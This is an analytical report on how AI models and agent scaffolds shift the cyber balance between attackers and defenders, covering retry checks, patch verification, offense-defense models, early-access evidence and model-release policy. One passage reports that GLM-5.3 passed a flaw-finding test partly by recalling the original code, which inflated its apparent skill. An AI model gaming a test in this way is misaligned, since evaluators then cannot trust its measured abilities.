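Most real checks fall between these extremes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a formula for imperfect checks. In a simple case, the check accepts every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones. Each attempt then passes with probability s = p + f(1 − p), and the chance of ending with a right answer is (p ÷ s) × [1 − (1 − s)ᵏ].

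The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one attempt passes, which approaches 100% as attempts are added. The first part is the share of passing attempts that are right, and extra attempts don't change it. With p at 20%, the formula gives these results:

| Wrong attempts the check accepts | Success with 10 attempts | Limit with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 100% |
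| 5% | 78% | 83% |
| 20% | 55% | 56% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% |
| All (no check) | 20% | 20% |

The simplest check on a patch, whether it stops the original crash, misses many bad patches. On PatchBench, just over half of the patches that passed it also passed Shen and colleagues' stricter checks. The best agent's patches nearly always stopped the crash, so a scaffold that retried only when the crash persisted would rarely retry. This may be one reason larger budgets barely raised the scores.

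Weak checks may be a particular problem for weak models. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) ran more thorough tests on solutions that had passed the usual tests for short programming problems. The weaker the model, the more often its passing solutions were wrong. Some models would not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

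Later attempts are also riskier than early ones, because a model needs them mostly on hard problems, where a solution that passes the check is more likely to be wrong. When Stroebl and colleagues subtracted points for wrong solutions, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero. The study used old models and simple problems, but maintainers face the same trade-off if a bad patch is worse for them than having no patch yet.

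### Four attempts on CWE-bench

On CWE-bench, which tests whether agents can find and repair flaws without hints, retries helped less than the simple formula predicts. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 67.1% of single attempts and solved 79.2% of the tasks at least once in four tries. It would have solved about 99% if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

The tasks varied in difficulty. Opus 5.5 solved 132 of the 250 tasks in all four attempts and 52 in none, so retrying made a difference on only the remaining 66. Iyengar describes a similar pattern in mathematics, where an older model solved problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, the model would have a 96% chance of solving one within ten tries. Based on its solve rates for individual problems, the average chance is only 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

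This limit applies to attackers too. In the CyberEvolver experiments, going from 4 to 16 attempts with a fixed scaffold added only 1.4 points, even though the benchmark detected successful attacks. A perfect check doesn't help with a task the model always fails, so the 89% in the example above is probably too high for either side.

For defenders, the 79.2% also depends on knowing which of the four patches is right. CWE-bench checks them using exploits and tests that the agent never sees. If a maintainer picked one of the four at random, the success rate would fall back to 67.1%.

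Cheaper models have more to gain from a good check. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 57.6% on one attempt to 73.6% on four, which is higher than any model's single-attempt score. Its four attempts cost about $0.16 in total, compared with $1.85 for one attempt by Opus 5.5. GLM 5.3, which had the lowest single-attempt score, gained the most, at 21.6 points. With a reliable check, a defender could replace an expensive model with several attempts by a cheap one.

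The most direct test of the argument would give one model extra attempts at both attack and repair, with only the checks each side would have in practice. None of these experiments does this.

### One flaw against all of them

A related argument is that an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to fix them all. If a program has ten flaws and a defender has a 90% chance of fixing each, the chance of fixing all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

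This disadvantage also depends on whether the defender can check repairs. If the defender can recognise a failed repair and try once more, the chance of fixing each flaw rises to 99% and the chance of fixing all ten to 90%. Flaws are also often related, which makes several easier to fix together. One program in the AI Cyber Challenge had the same mistake in five places within a large function, and Zhang and colleagues report that some systems recognised the pattern and repaired all five, including some for which they had no crashing input.

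The multiplication can work against attackers too. An attack that needs five stages, each 90% reliable, succeeds only 59% of the time. GLM-5.3's attack on Firefox, for example, had to get past several protections. A flaw the defender missed also helps only an attacker who can find and exploit it. The argument is therefore strongest for software with many unrelated flaws, any one of which is enough to get in.

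### Running the attack against the patch

Defenders can use the same check as attackers by running a known attack against each patch. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) requires the attack to work on the original program, fail on the patched one, and work again once the patch is removed. The last step helps to rule out a broken test as the reason the attack failed. All 23 patches passed, but they covered only three programs, two of them exercises. The paper doesn't treat the result as a measure of whether patches are correct in general.

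*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such a check misses, using 101 known flaws in C, C++ and Java projects. One agent writes an attack, and another changes the program until the attack fails. The first agent then looks for a different attack on the same flaw in the patched program, and the patch must stop that one too. The patching agent can't alter the attacks, and an attack that fails to run doesn't count as blocked. In the main comparison, both agents used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, whose size is not public.

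In 41 of the 101 runs, the attacking agent got past a patch that had already stopped its first attack. Some of these successes may have been variations on the same route, because no automatic check could rule that out. Iranmanesh and colleagues then scored the final patches against attacks that people had written separately and the agents had never seen:

| What guided the patch | Attacks stopped, of those the official fix stops | Attacks stopped, of those the official fix misses |
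|---|---|---|
| A description of the flaw | 78.1% | 42.1% |
| The description and one working attack | 80.9% | 47.1% |
| The description and repeated new attacks | 84.7% | 62.5% |

The gains from a single attack could be due to chance, but the further gains from repeated attacks are unlikely to be. The single-attack gains were limited partly because the method needs a working attack before it can start. The agent never produced one for two flaws, so they went unpatched. In another case, having the attack led the agent to repair only the route that attack used, while the agent given just a description of the flaw had repaired more.

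Repeated attacks are therefore a much better check than a single one, but the full method cost $2.09 per flaw on average, compared with $0.45 for patching from the description alone. DeepSeek V4 Flash came close to Haiku's result with the full method, stopping 82.1% of the first group of attacks for $0.54 per flaw. The search also had no natural stopping point, since four of the eight runs that reached the fourth and last round still produced a new attack.

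How well this check works depends on how well the defender's agent can attack. A scaffold that makes a model better at exploitation could therefore also help defenders who use it to test their patches. Zhuo and colleagues similarly argue that defenders need agents with offensive skills to anticipate attacks.

### Tests, source code and human review

Defenders usually have the software's own tests, which are good for detecting whether a patch has broken a known feature. About a fifth of the patches on PatchBench failed them. But when Shen and colleagues stopped comparing each program's output with that of a correctly repaired version, the average score rose by 8.1 points, so the remaining checks had missed many bad patches. A maintainer fixing a new flaw doesn't yet have a correct version. They can compare the patched program with the old one, but then a patch that rightly changes the program's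 behaviour looks wrong.

With the source code, defenders can also rebuild the program and fuzz it after each repair. Extra checks like these seem to help. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler agents the contest's flaws, and experts rejected 38% and 46% of the patches that had passed every automatic check. For the two highest-scoring teams, 16% and 21% of patches were wrong. The more accurate teams tested patches against several attacks, fuzzed them or had a model review them, though their systems also differed in other ways.

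Model reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. In the mathematics data Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight AI judges. When errors overlap this much, a majority vote can make the accepted answers less reliable. Adding more reviewing agents to a scaffold may therefore help less than having it run the software again.

Human review is more dependable. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes expert judgement as usually reliable but too labour-intensive for today's backlogs. In the contest study, the two simpler agents cost $222 and $120 in model fees, while checking each agent's patches took a person-week.

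People also miss problems in patches. An earlier survey, also called *SoK* (2025), cites research that found that about 12% of security patches were defective. For 40 of the 101 flaws in P2Patch, Iranmanesh and colleagues found at least one attack that still worked after the official fix. Developers later closed 14 of these gaps, one of them more than nine years after the original fix. Human review therefore makes most sense for a small number of important patches that have already passed good automatic checks.

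### Attackers who can't retry freely

An attacker gets the clearest feedback from a private copy of the target. Getting a copy is realistic for a browser or an open-source library, but much less so for a company's internal system. Against a remote target, the attacker may not know why an attempt failed. If a server doesn't answer, the exploit may have crashed it, a firewall may have blocked the request, or the owner may already have installed the patch.

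Failed attempts can also get the attacker locked out. Wei and colleagues allow only one attempt in such cases, but many real targets are probably less strict. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of success, and each failure has a 20% chance of locking the attacker out permanently. An attacker allowed up to ten attempts then succeeds 55% of the time. This matches the table's result for a check that accepts 20% of wrong attempts, because in both cases each failure has a 20% chance of ending the search.

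Active defenders can make retries even riskier. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites tests in which defending agents limited attackers' success rate to between 0% and 55%, depending on the set-up. At the upper end, an active defender may still lose more than half the time.

Being locked out matters less to an attacker with many targets. Zhuo and colleagues consider attackers who want the largest total profit and don't care which victims it comes from. If each of 1,000 organisations allowed only one attempt and 2% of attempts succeeded, the attacker would still get into about 20 of them. The PaperCut campaign, which reached hundreds of organisations, was closer to this case than to a long attack on a single target. Attackers in such a campaign can rehearse on a private copy and then spread their failures across many victims, but the more systems they attack, the sooner defenders are likely to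 notice and start patching.

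## From unequal uplift to the balance between attackers and defenders

A scaffold can help defenders more than attackers in every test and still leave users less safe. An attacker can try many victims and fail with some of them, but succeeds only where someone has left a flaw open. Benchmarks don't measure how often that happens, which depends on who adopts the new tools, how fast users install fixes, how much a mistake hurts each side and how many flaws remain.

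Suppose a new scaffold raises the share of known flaws that maintainers patch correctly from 50% to 90%, and the share that attackers can exploit from 20% to 30%. Defenders gain more in both percentage points and proportion. Suppose also that all attackers adopt the scaffold at once, but only one in five maintainers adopts it, because a bad patch can break a product and someone has to review each one. The average patch rate then rises only to 58%. The first row below assumes that half of users install a patch within a month. The second assumes that every maintainer adopts the scaffold and 90% of users install the patch.

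| Adoption and installation | Chance that a user is protected from a given flaw | Chance that the flaw is open and attackers can exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| One maintainer in five, half of users | 25% → 29% | 15% → 21% |
| All maintainers, 90% of users | 45% → 81% | 11% → 6% |

The same scaffold raises the risk in the first case and roughly halves it in the second. The calculation treats patching, installation and exploitation as independent, but they may not be, because real attackers would try to choose flaws that users are slow to fix.

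### Skill, cost and value

Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, argues that the many analysts who believe cyberspace favours attackers have neither defined the balance clearly nor measured it. In a Belfer Center policy brief on the same research, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Slayton proposes comparing the value of an attack to the attacker, minus its cost, with the value of defence to the defender, minus its cost.

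On this definition, an equal saving can have unequal effects. Suppose a scaffold cuts $10,000 from the cost of both an attack and the defence against it. A criminal who expects to earn $15,000 from an attack would not launch it at a cost of $20,000, but would at $10,000. A defender who was going to fix the flaw anyway also saves $10,000, but the software is no safer.

Costs depend largely on skill. In Slayton's view, attackers seem to have an advantage mainly because their goals are simpler and many defenders manage their systems badly. Large systems contain so many flaws that defenders are unlikely to find them all first. But an organisation can check its software before release, scan it continually and install updates promptly. It also has full access to its own systems, while an attacker has only a few ways in. A scaffold can do some of the skilled work for both sides, but it can't make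 a badly run organisation install its updates.

Slayton's main case is Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment. It probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. The attackers spent much of the money on intelligence about how the plant worked, which its engineers knew but had not stored on any computer. Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, thinks Stuxnet is probably an outlier. It is a poor guide to crimes like the PaperCut campaign, in which the attacker needed no such knowledge of each victim.

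Slayton concludes that a balance is meaningful only for a specific operation between specific opponents. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) adds that asking which way a technology pushes the balance is more useful than asking which side is ahead. This is the distinction between uplift and level.

### Why equal growth can help either side

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws. In their model, a system has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. A flaw becomes a zero-day for the attacker if the defender has missed it. The expected number of zero-days is

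E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) ÷ N

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which can't exceed N. The rest is the share of all flaws that the defender misses. The two sides search independently, so on average the defender misses the same share of the attacker's finds. With ten flaws and equal effort, the formula gives these results:

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender misses | Expected zero-days |
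|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 60% | 2.4 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

If a scaffold doubles both sides' finds from two flaws to four, the attacker's zero-days rise from 1.6 to 2.4. Doubling from four to eight brings them back down to 1.6. The attacker keeps most of its finds when both sides find few flaws, because they mostly find different ones, but loses most of them once the defender has found nearly everything. In this model, doubling both sides' finds helps the attacker if the defender was finding less than a third of the flaws, provided the attacker doesn't run out of flaws to find.

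Defenders have found an unknown share of the flaws in real software, so the model can't show which half of the table applies today. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider the short-term effect of automated discovery ambiguous. Better tools may help attackers at first, but they may also lead both sides to the same flaws, which helps defenders. In the extreme case, where both sides run the same scaffold and it always finds the same flaws, the attacker gets no zero-days.

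The evidence is mixed on whether separate runs find the same flaws. GLM-5.3 rediscovered the same Firefox flaw in every attempt, but separate runs of Cloudflare's early set-up often found different ones. A defender who scans once with the attacker's own tool would therefore probably miss some of what the attacker finds.

Two of the model's conditions are hard to meet in practice. One is that a flaw is useless to the attacker once the defender has found it, but the attacker can still use it until someone has fixed it and users have installed the fix. The other is that defenders can eventually find nearly all the flaws, which they can't do if developers add new ones faster than defenders remove the old ones. AI-written code could affect both rates.

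Garfinkel and Dafoe contrast this with missile defence, where each interceptor has some chance of missing. If both sides fire twice as many missiles, about twice as many get through, and the defender may never reach the point where more effort helps. The same may be true of software that users rarely update. If a fixed share of systems is never patched, publishing twice as many flaws leaves those systems with twice as many flaws known to attackers.

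The model also assumes that defenders look for flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes this objection and distinguishes leading-edge organisations from trailing-edge ones, which are slower to adopt new defences. If an attacker finds four flaws and the defender doesn't look, all four are zero-days. The same scaffold could make a small hospital less safe even if it makes a large software company safer.

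### The case for attackers

In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) reviewed the use of AI at each step of attack and defence and rated each step on a four-level scale, from no demonstrated effect to large-scale use. Attackers were already using AI on a large scale to deceive people, for example through phishing and faked voices. Defenders had tried it in real systems for testing software and detecting attacks, but its use for triage was mostly limited to research. Guo and colleagues found no demonstrated effect on developing and deploying fixes. They concluded that AI would probably benefit attackers more in the short term.

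These ratings are from April 2025, and the one for fixes is partly out of date. On CWE-bench, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash now finds and repairs more than half of the flaws for a few cents each. But the benchmark doesn't cover deploying the patches, where the review also found no effect, so that part of the argument still stands. Guo and colleagues expect that the balance could later shift towards defenders, and they recommend giving defenders early access to new models.

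Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues (2026) go further in *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* and say that live contests between AI agents have refuted the claim that attackers have an advantage. Those contests were the 23 matches on Hack The Box, which were too few to support that conclusion.

Irregular's *Offense at Scale* makes a different argument, that most organisations rely on "attacker scarcity". A software company with 50 employees rarely faces an expert attack, because the few people who could carry one out have more valuable targets. AI weakens that protection if it makes expert work easier. Even if AI only speeds up the slowest step of an attack, the same people can attack more targets. Attackers can then concentrate on the weakest point, while defenders have to review every change and investigate every alert.

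Zhuo and colleagues add an economic reason to expect attacks on obscure software. An exploit costs about the same to develop whether the program has a thousand users or a million, so attackers have concentrated on popular products. Suppose each victim is worth $100 to an attacker. An exploit that costs $50,000 pays for itself only after 500 victims, but one that costs $2,000, roughly the price of Mythos Preview's Windows exploits, needs only 20. Many embedded devices and niche web services have enough users to supply 20 victims and few people to maintain them.

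Irregular also gives a good reply to its own argument, which is that attackers who get past the weakest point may not find everything behind it open. If an organisation separates its systems and limits what each account can do, each further layer reduces what attackers gain for their effort. In the PaperCut campaign, the attacker seldom took full control of the wider network, though they didn't always try. But layers help only if someone maintains them, and the small organisations that AI brings within attackers' reach are often the least able to maintain them.

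### The case for defenders

Anthropic expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. Its paper *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares language models to fuzzers. When fuzzers became widely used, people feared they would help attackers find flaws faster. They did, but they are now a standard defense for open-source projects. Carlini and colleagues think language models will follow the same course once developers use them to fix flaws before new code ships.

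This argument is strong because developers see their code before anyone else does, so they can run every available tool on it first. A flaw they remove before release has no patch gap, because nobody has to install a fix. Uplift in finding and patching flaws then reaches every user, which it doesn't do for software already in use.

A great deal of software is already in use, and fixing its vulnerabilities takes people and time. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched. Most had been found recently, so this figure is weak evidence of how many will remain unpatched. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) describes the problem as moving from unknown flaws to known but unfixed ones.

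The comparison with fuzzers is also imperfect. Fuzzers only produce crashes, so attackers still needed experts to write exploits. Mythos Preview can write exploits itself. Carlini and colleagues accept that attackers could gain more in the short term if AI companies release such models carelessly, and they expect a difficult transition either way. Anthropic also sells these models, so it has a financial interest in expecting them to do more good than harm.

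### Firms with early access to Mythos Preview

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides the best evidence so far from outside the laboratory. Under Project Glasswing, 12 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, had early access to Mythos Preview, and IBM joined in May. Chinese firms could never get the model. Mosk compared the 13 members with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026, using public vulnerability records.

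Mosk used difference-in-differences, measuring how much monthly disclosures changed at the firms with access and subtracting the change at the firms without it. This removes the influence of permanent differences between firms and of events that affected all firms equally. It isolates the effect of access only if disclosures in the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same proportional rate. As a check, Mosk repeated the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier and correctly found no effect.

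Chinese firms disclose flaws under different rules and are generally much smaller, so Mosk also used a second comparison group of 26 large firms from other countries. Some of these firms may have gained access in June 2026, so that comparison ends in May.

| Outcome at the firms with access | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities disclosed | Up about 120% | Up about 40% |
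| Share exploited within one month | Down 0.9 points, from 1.4% | Down 0.6 points, from 1.6% (could be chance) |
| Share exploited within three months | Down 0.8 points, from 1.7% (could be chance) | Down 1.2 points, from 1.9% |
| Number exploited | No reliable estimate | No detectable change |

The two estimates for disclosures conflict less than they seem to, because most of the rise came after May and the gain over Chinese firms was also modest in the first two months. The extra flaws were not trivial. Disclosures of high-impact vulnerabilities rose to about two and a half times their earlier level relative to Chinese firms, and disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm rose about as much as disclosures of flaws that a crash reveals.

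The model's share of the rise is less clear. The firms' own teams went from about 4 credited finds per firm each month to 32, but that accounts for only about a third of the increase. Reports from outside researchers roughly tripled, even though independent researchers didn't have Mythos Preview. Some of these reports could have come from Anthropic or another member, since Mosk counts anyone outside the affected company as external. Others may have come from people using public models. The programme also brought up to $100 million in usage credits and probably a good deal of management attention.

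Firms with access fixed reported flaws as fast as before. Mosk measured this with flaws that outsiders had reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerabilities and passes them to vendors. The estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. But the initiative normally publishes its record of a flaw only after the vendor has shipped a fix, so the data leave out flaws still waiting for one. Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within a month, while Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month. There could be a long queue of unfixed flaws that these records don't show.

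The fall in the share of vulnerabilities exploited does not show that attacks fell. Before the launch, the 13 firms disclosed about 377 vulnerabilities a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them, or 1.7%, within three months. If the firms disclosed about 845 a month and attackers still exploited 6.5, the share would drop to 0.8%. Mosk calls this dilution and describes the decline as "suggestive rather than established". The count of exploited flaws is also too imprecise to rule out a moderate rise or fall in attacks, though it does rule out a doubling.

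Dilution also affects the share of zero-days. When a company finds a flaw by scanning its code, it did not discover that flaw through an attack. Adding many such flaws lowers the share that attackers were already using, whether or not defenders found any flaw before an attacker did.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts that the number of zero-days will fall substantially if only the defender improves. With ten flaws and an attacker who finds four, doubling the defender's finds from four to eight cuts the expected zero-days from 2.4 to 0.8. Mosk found no change in their number. This doesn't refute the model, because before the launch attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used in those six months. The firms also have only about four zero-days a month, too few to reveal even a large change quickly. Still, nobody has yet shown that early access prevented attacks.

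Mosk also found that outside researchers who had worked only on these firms' products reported 57% fewer flaws in them after the launch, and about two and a half times as many as before in the products of other non-Chinese companies. Part of the decline may continue an earlier trend. If the rest is due to the programme, some of the programme's benefit reached companies that never had the model.

The study has three limits as evidence about scaffolds. It measures the effect of access to a model, and firms in both groups could build any scaffolds they liked. It also covers a period in which attackers lacked the same model, so it can't show what happens when both sides improve together. Finally, Mosk could see when vendors published fixes but not when users installed them.

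### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, two critical flaws in PHP, which an estimated 70% of websites use, set off a public race between defenders and attackers, with defenders ahead at the start. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. Security researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (October 2026).

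Defenders lost much of their lead when details of the PHP flaws leaked before the planned announcement (Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*). PHP released its fixes on 21 October. Amazon later found that someone had tried to use the flaws on 17 October (Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*). Large-scale activity began shortly after the release, and many servers were running outdated versions of PHP (Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*).

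Most of those attempts seem to have been probes. By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026). The same day, Fadilpašić's *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (2026) reported another flaw that would not get an emergency patch.

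AI may have helped both sides here, but nobody has published a measure of how much, so the case isn't evidence about uplift. It does show that the outcome depended little on finding the flaws or writing the patches. Secrecy failed, and millions of site owners then had to act. Some took their sites offline until they could update, which protected them but interrupted service. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment suggests that owners who wait weeks to update can no longer count on attackers being slow.

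### Equal and unequal uplift in practice

Equal uplift favours attackers where fixes don't reach users. If the maker of a home router has stopped issuing updates, a scaffold that improves patching doesn't help the router's owners, but attackers still get the full benefit of one that improves exploitation. Most of the exploited Chinese flaws in Mosk's data were in routers and cameras, which attackers can take over in large numbers.

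Equal improvement in scaffolding favours defenders where one organisation controls the software and every copy of it. A company that runs its own web service can search code that outsiders can't see, and any patch it installs reaches all its users at once. An attacker with an equally improved scaffold has to work from outside, against a target that may change the same day.

Unequal uplift can also favour the side that gained less. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model with ten flaws, if the attacker goes from finding one flaw to finding two and the defender goes from one to three, expected zero-days rise from 0.9 to 1.4 even though the defender gained more. The attacker gains more if it goes from four to nine while the defender goes from four to eight, but expected zero-days fall from 2.4 to 1.8.

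A large gain can make little difference if it comes at a step that wasn't the bottleneck. Relative to the large non-Chinese firms, the number of flaws with published exploit code rose by about two thirds at the firms Mosk studied, but the number that attackers used did not detectably change. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most profitable flaws. If so, a scaffold that only writes more exploits would help attackers little in the short term, while one that also selects targets and carries out the attacks could help them a lot.

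## What this means for releasing a model or a scaffold

A developer can decide who gets a model, when, and on what terms, though it can't make users install patches. Someone who has built a good scaffold faces a similar choice about releasing it. Both decisions depend on what the tests measured, what attackers could get without the release, and whether a mistake could be reversed.

### What the tests measured

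Government tests of recent open-weight models have concentrated on attack. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on breaking into several simulated networks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used ExploitBench and capture-the-flag puzzles. It also used SWE-bench Verified, but that benchmark tests general programming. The two assessments show how capable GLM-5.2 would be in an attacker's hands, but not how well it patches vulnerabilities or triages alerts.

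Neither institute tested only the bare model. AISI allowed five attempts at each short task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and up to 100 million tokens per run on the networks. It didn't tune its set-up for the open-weight models, so it thinks the results probably understate their best performance slightly, but gives no figure. The token limit doesn't seem to have distorted the comparison, because the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones when AISI raised the limit to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks.

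CAISI switched off the safeguards that developers place around their closed models, but not the refusals trained into the models. Those refusals probably made little difference to GLM-5.2's score, because the model refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks in a separate safeguards test. Smaller choices did affect other parts of the assessment, such as mathematics, where scores were 5% to 10% lower without a short prompt from Z.ai that set the answer format.

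The European Union's code of practice calls for state-of-the-art elicitation, and at least one developer's framework matches elicitation effort to the attackers the developer expects. But a pre-release test can use only the scaffolds that exist at the time. Suppose a developer won't release a model that can exploit more than 30% of the flaws in a test set, and its new model exploits 20% in a plain scaffold. A gain of 13.6 points, the average that CyberEvolver achieved by revising scaffolds after failures, would bring the model to 33.6%, over the limit. The gain might be smaller on the developer's test set, so the developer would have to measure it.

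Further training can add more capability. According to Z.ai, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. But it scores more than twice as high on exploitation benchmarks, and Z.ai announced it only about two months after releasing GLM-5.2. Few attackers have Z.ai's resources, but testing GLM-5.2 alone would not have shown how much more its base model could do with further training.

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk", because attackers use a model with a scaffold and tools. Booz Allen consults on cyber defence, so it has an interest in the threat looking serious, but earlier evidence supports the point. In June 2025, Anthropic reported that models with no special security training could carry out multistage attacks on networks of dozens of machines once they had a suitable toolkit.

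Tests can also overstate what a model can do. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an experiment in which Irregular inserted flaws into open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In some of these runs, recall only supported a finding the model had already made, so the true discovery rate isn't necessarily 80% lower. But a model that remembers the original code can spot a change without understanding why it is dangerous, and that wouldn't help it find flaws in code it has never seen.

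The margin a developer needs for later scaffolds depends on how it releases the model. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can retest it when a better scaffold appears and restrict access if necessary. A developer that publishes the weights has to leave enough margin for all later improvements before release. No government assessment mentioned here quantifies that margin.

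### What attackers can already download

A new model adds little to an attacker's abilities if an equally capable one is already available without restrictions. Evaluators therefore estimate how many months the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. In July, AISI put the lag in cyber capability at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI put it at 6 to 7 months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the gap had stayed about the same.

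| Source | Open-weight model | Closed model or level it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| Barry, combined cyber index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | The closed frontier at an earlier date | 6 to 7 months |
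| AISI, three newer networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 4 months, or 5 to the release of the weights |

Open-weight models' lag in cyber ability differs from their lag in general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier overall and another open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, 177 days behind. According to *how far behind are open models*, public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, but this is less of a concern for AISI's results, which come from its own tasks.

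A lag in months also doesn't show how large the difference in ability is. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, describes a joint test with AISI of Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. A lag of a few months can mean a large gap in ability when closed models have just improved sharply, as they did in spring 2026.

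Extra time, a simple form of elicitation, can widen the gap between a stronger model and a weaker one. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's own results from a timed test of building attacks. GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. The extra four hours raised GLM-5.3's total by 24% and Mythos 5's by 36%.

None of these estimates covers small models. The open-weight models in the table need data-centre hardware, which an attacker can rent, but they can still be cheap to run. In AISI's tests, a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model.

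### How long a head start lasts

For defenders with access to the best closed models, the lag is time to find and fix flaws before attackers can download something similar. It may not be long enough. Carlini and colleagues commit to publishing the details of a flaw within 135 days of reporting it, which gives the maintainers time to fix it first. If the lag were four months, or about 120 days, and the maintainers took the full 135, even a flaw reported on the first day would still be open when a comparable open-weight model appeared. With a seven-month lag, users would have about 78 days to install the fix. Many maintainers work faster than this, but few flaws are reported on the first day.

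If a closed model stays restricted until an open-weight equivalent appears, defenders without access, such as small companies, get that level of ability on the same day as their attackers.

Scaffolds complicate the calculation because they can make an older model more dangerous after its release. Even a scaffold that helps open and closed models equally can shorten defenders' head start. Suppose an attack needs a 30% success rate to be worth attempting, and that closed models reached that rate this January while open-weight models will reach it next June with their present scaffold. A new scaffold that adds ten points to every model might bring the open-weight date forward to March. The gap between their success rates would stay the same, but defenders would have three fewer months to repair the flaws that such attacks exploit.

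### The value of being able to withdraw a model

An invented example shows why reversibility matters. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of bringing a net benefit of 1 unit per month and a 20% chance of doing net harm of 5 units per month, and the developer needs three months to recognise the harm. A developer that controls the model can then withdraw it, so the expected value over two years is 0.8 × 24 − 0.2 × 5 × 3 = 16.2. If the developer has published the weights, the harm continues for all 24 months, and the expected value is 0.8 × 24 − 0.2 × 5 × 24 = −4.8.

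| When another developer publishes an equivalent | Reversible release | Irreversible release |
|---|---|---|
| Not within two years | 16.2 | −4.8 |
| After six months | 1.8 | −1.2 |

The second row counts only the first six months, because after that the benefit and harm would happen anyway. A short lag therefore reduces, but doesn't eliminate, both the benefit of releasing a model and the damage from a mistake.

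The advantage of a reversible release also depends on noticing the harm quickly. In the six-month case, the expected value becomes negative if noticing it takes more than 4.8 months. That could easily happen, since victims rarely know which model an attacker used. Withdrawing a model doesn't remove exploits people have already built with it.

### Restricted and verified access

Anthropic chose the most restrictive form of release for Mythos Preview, giving it only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. The evidence on attack strongly supported this choice. Carlini and colleagues reran an earlier experiment on flaws in Firefox, in which Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked it to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning. Attackers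 would need little scaffolding to use this ability, so Anthropic couldn't rely on them lacking the skill to build it.

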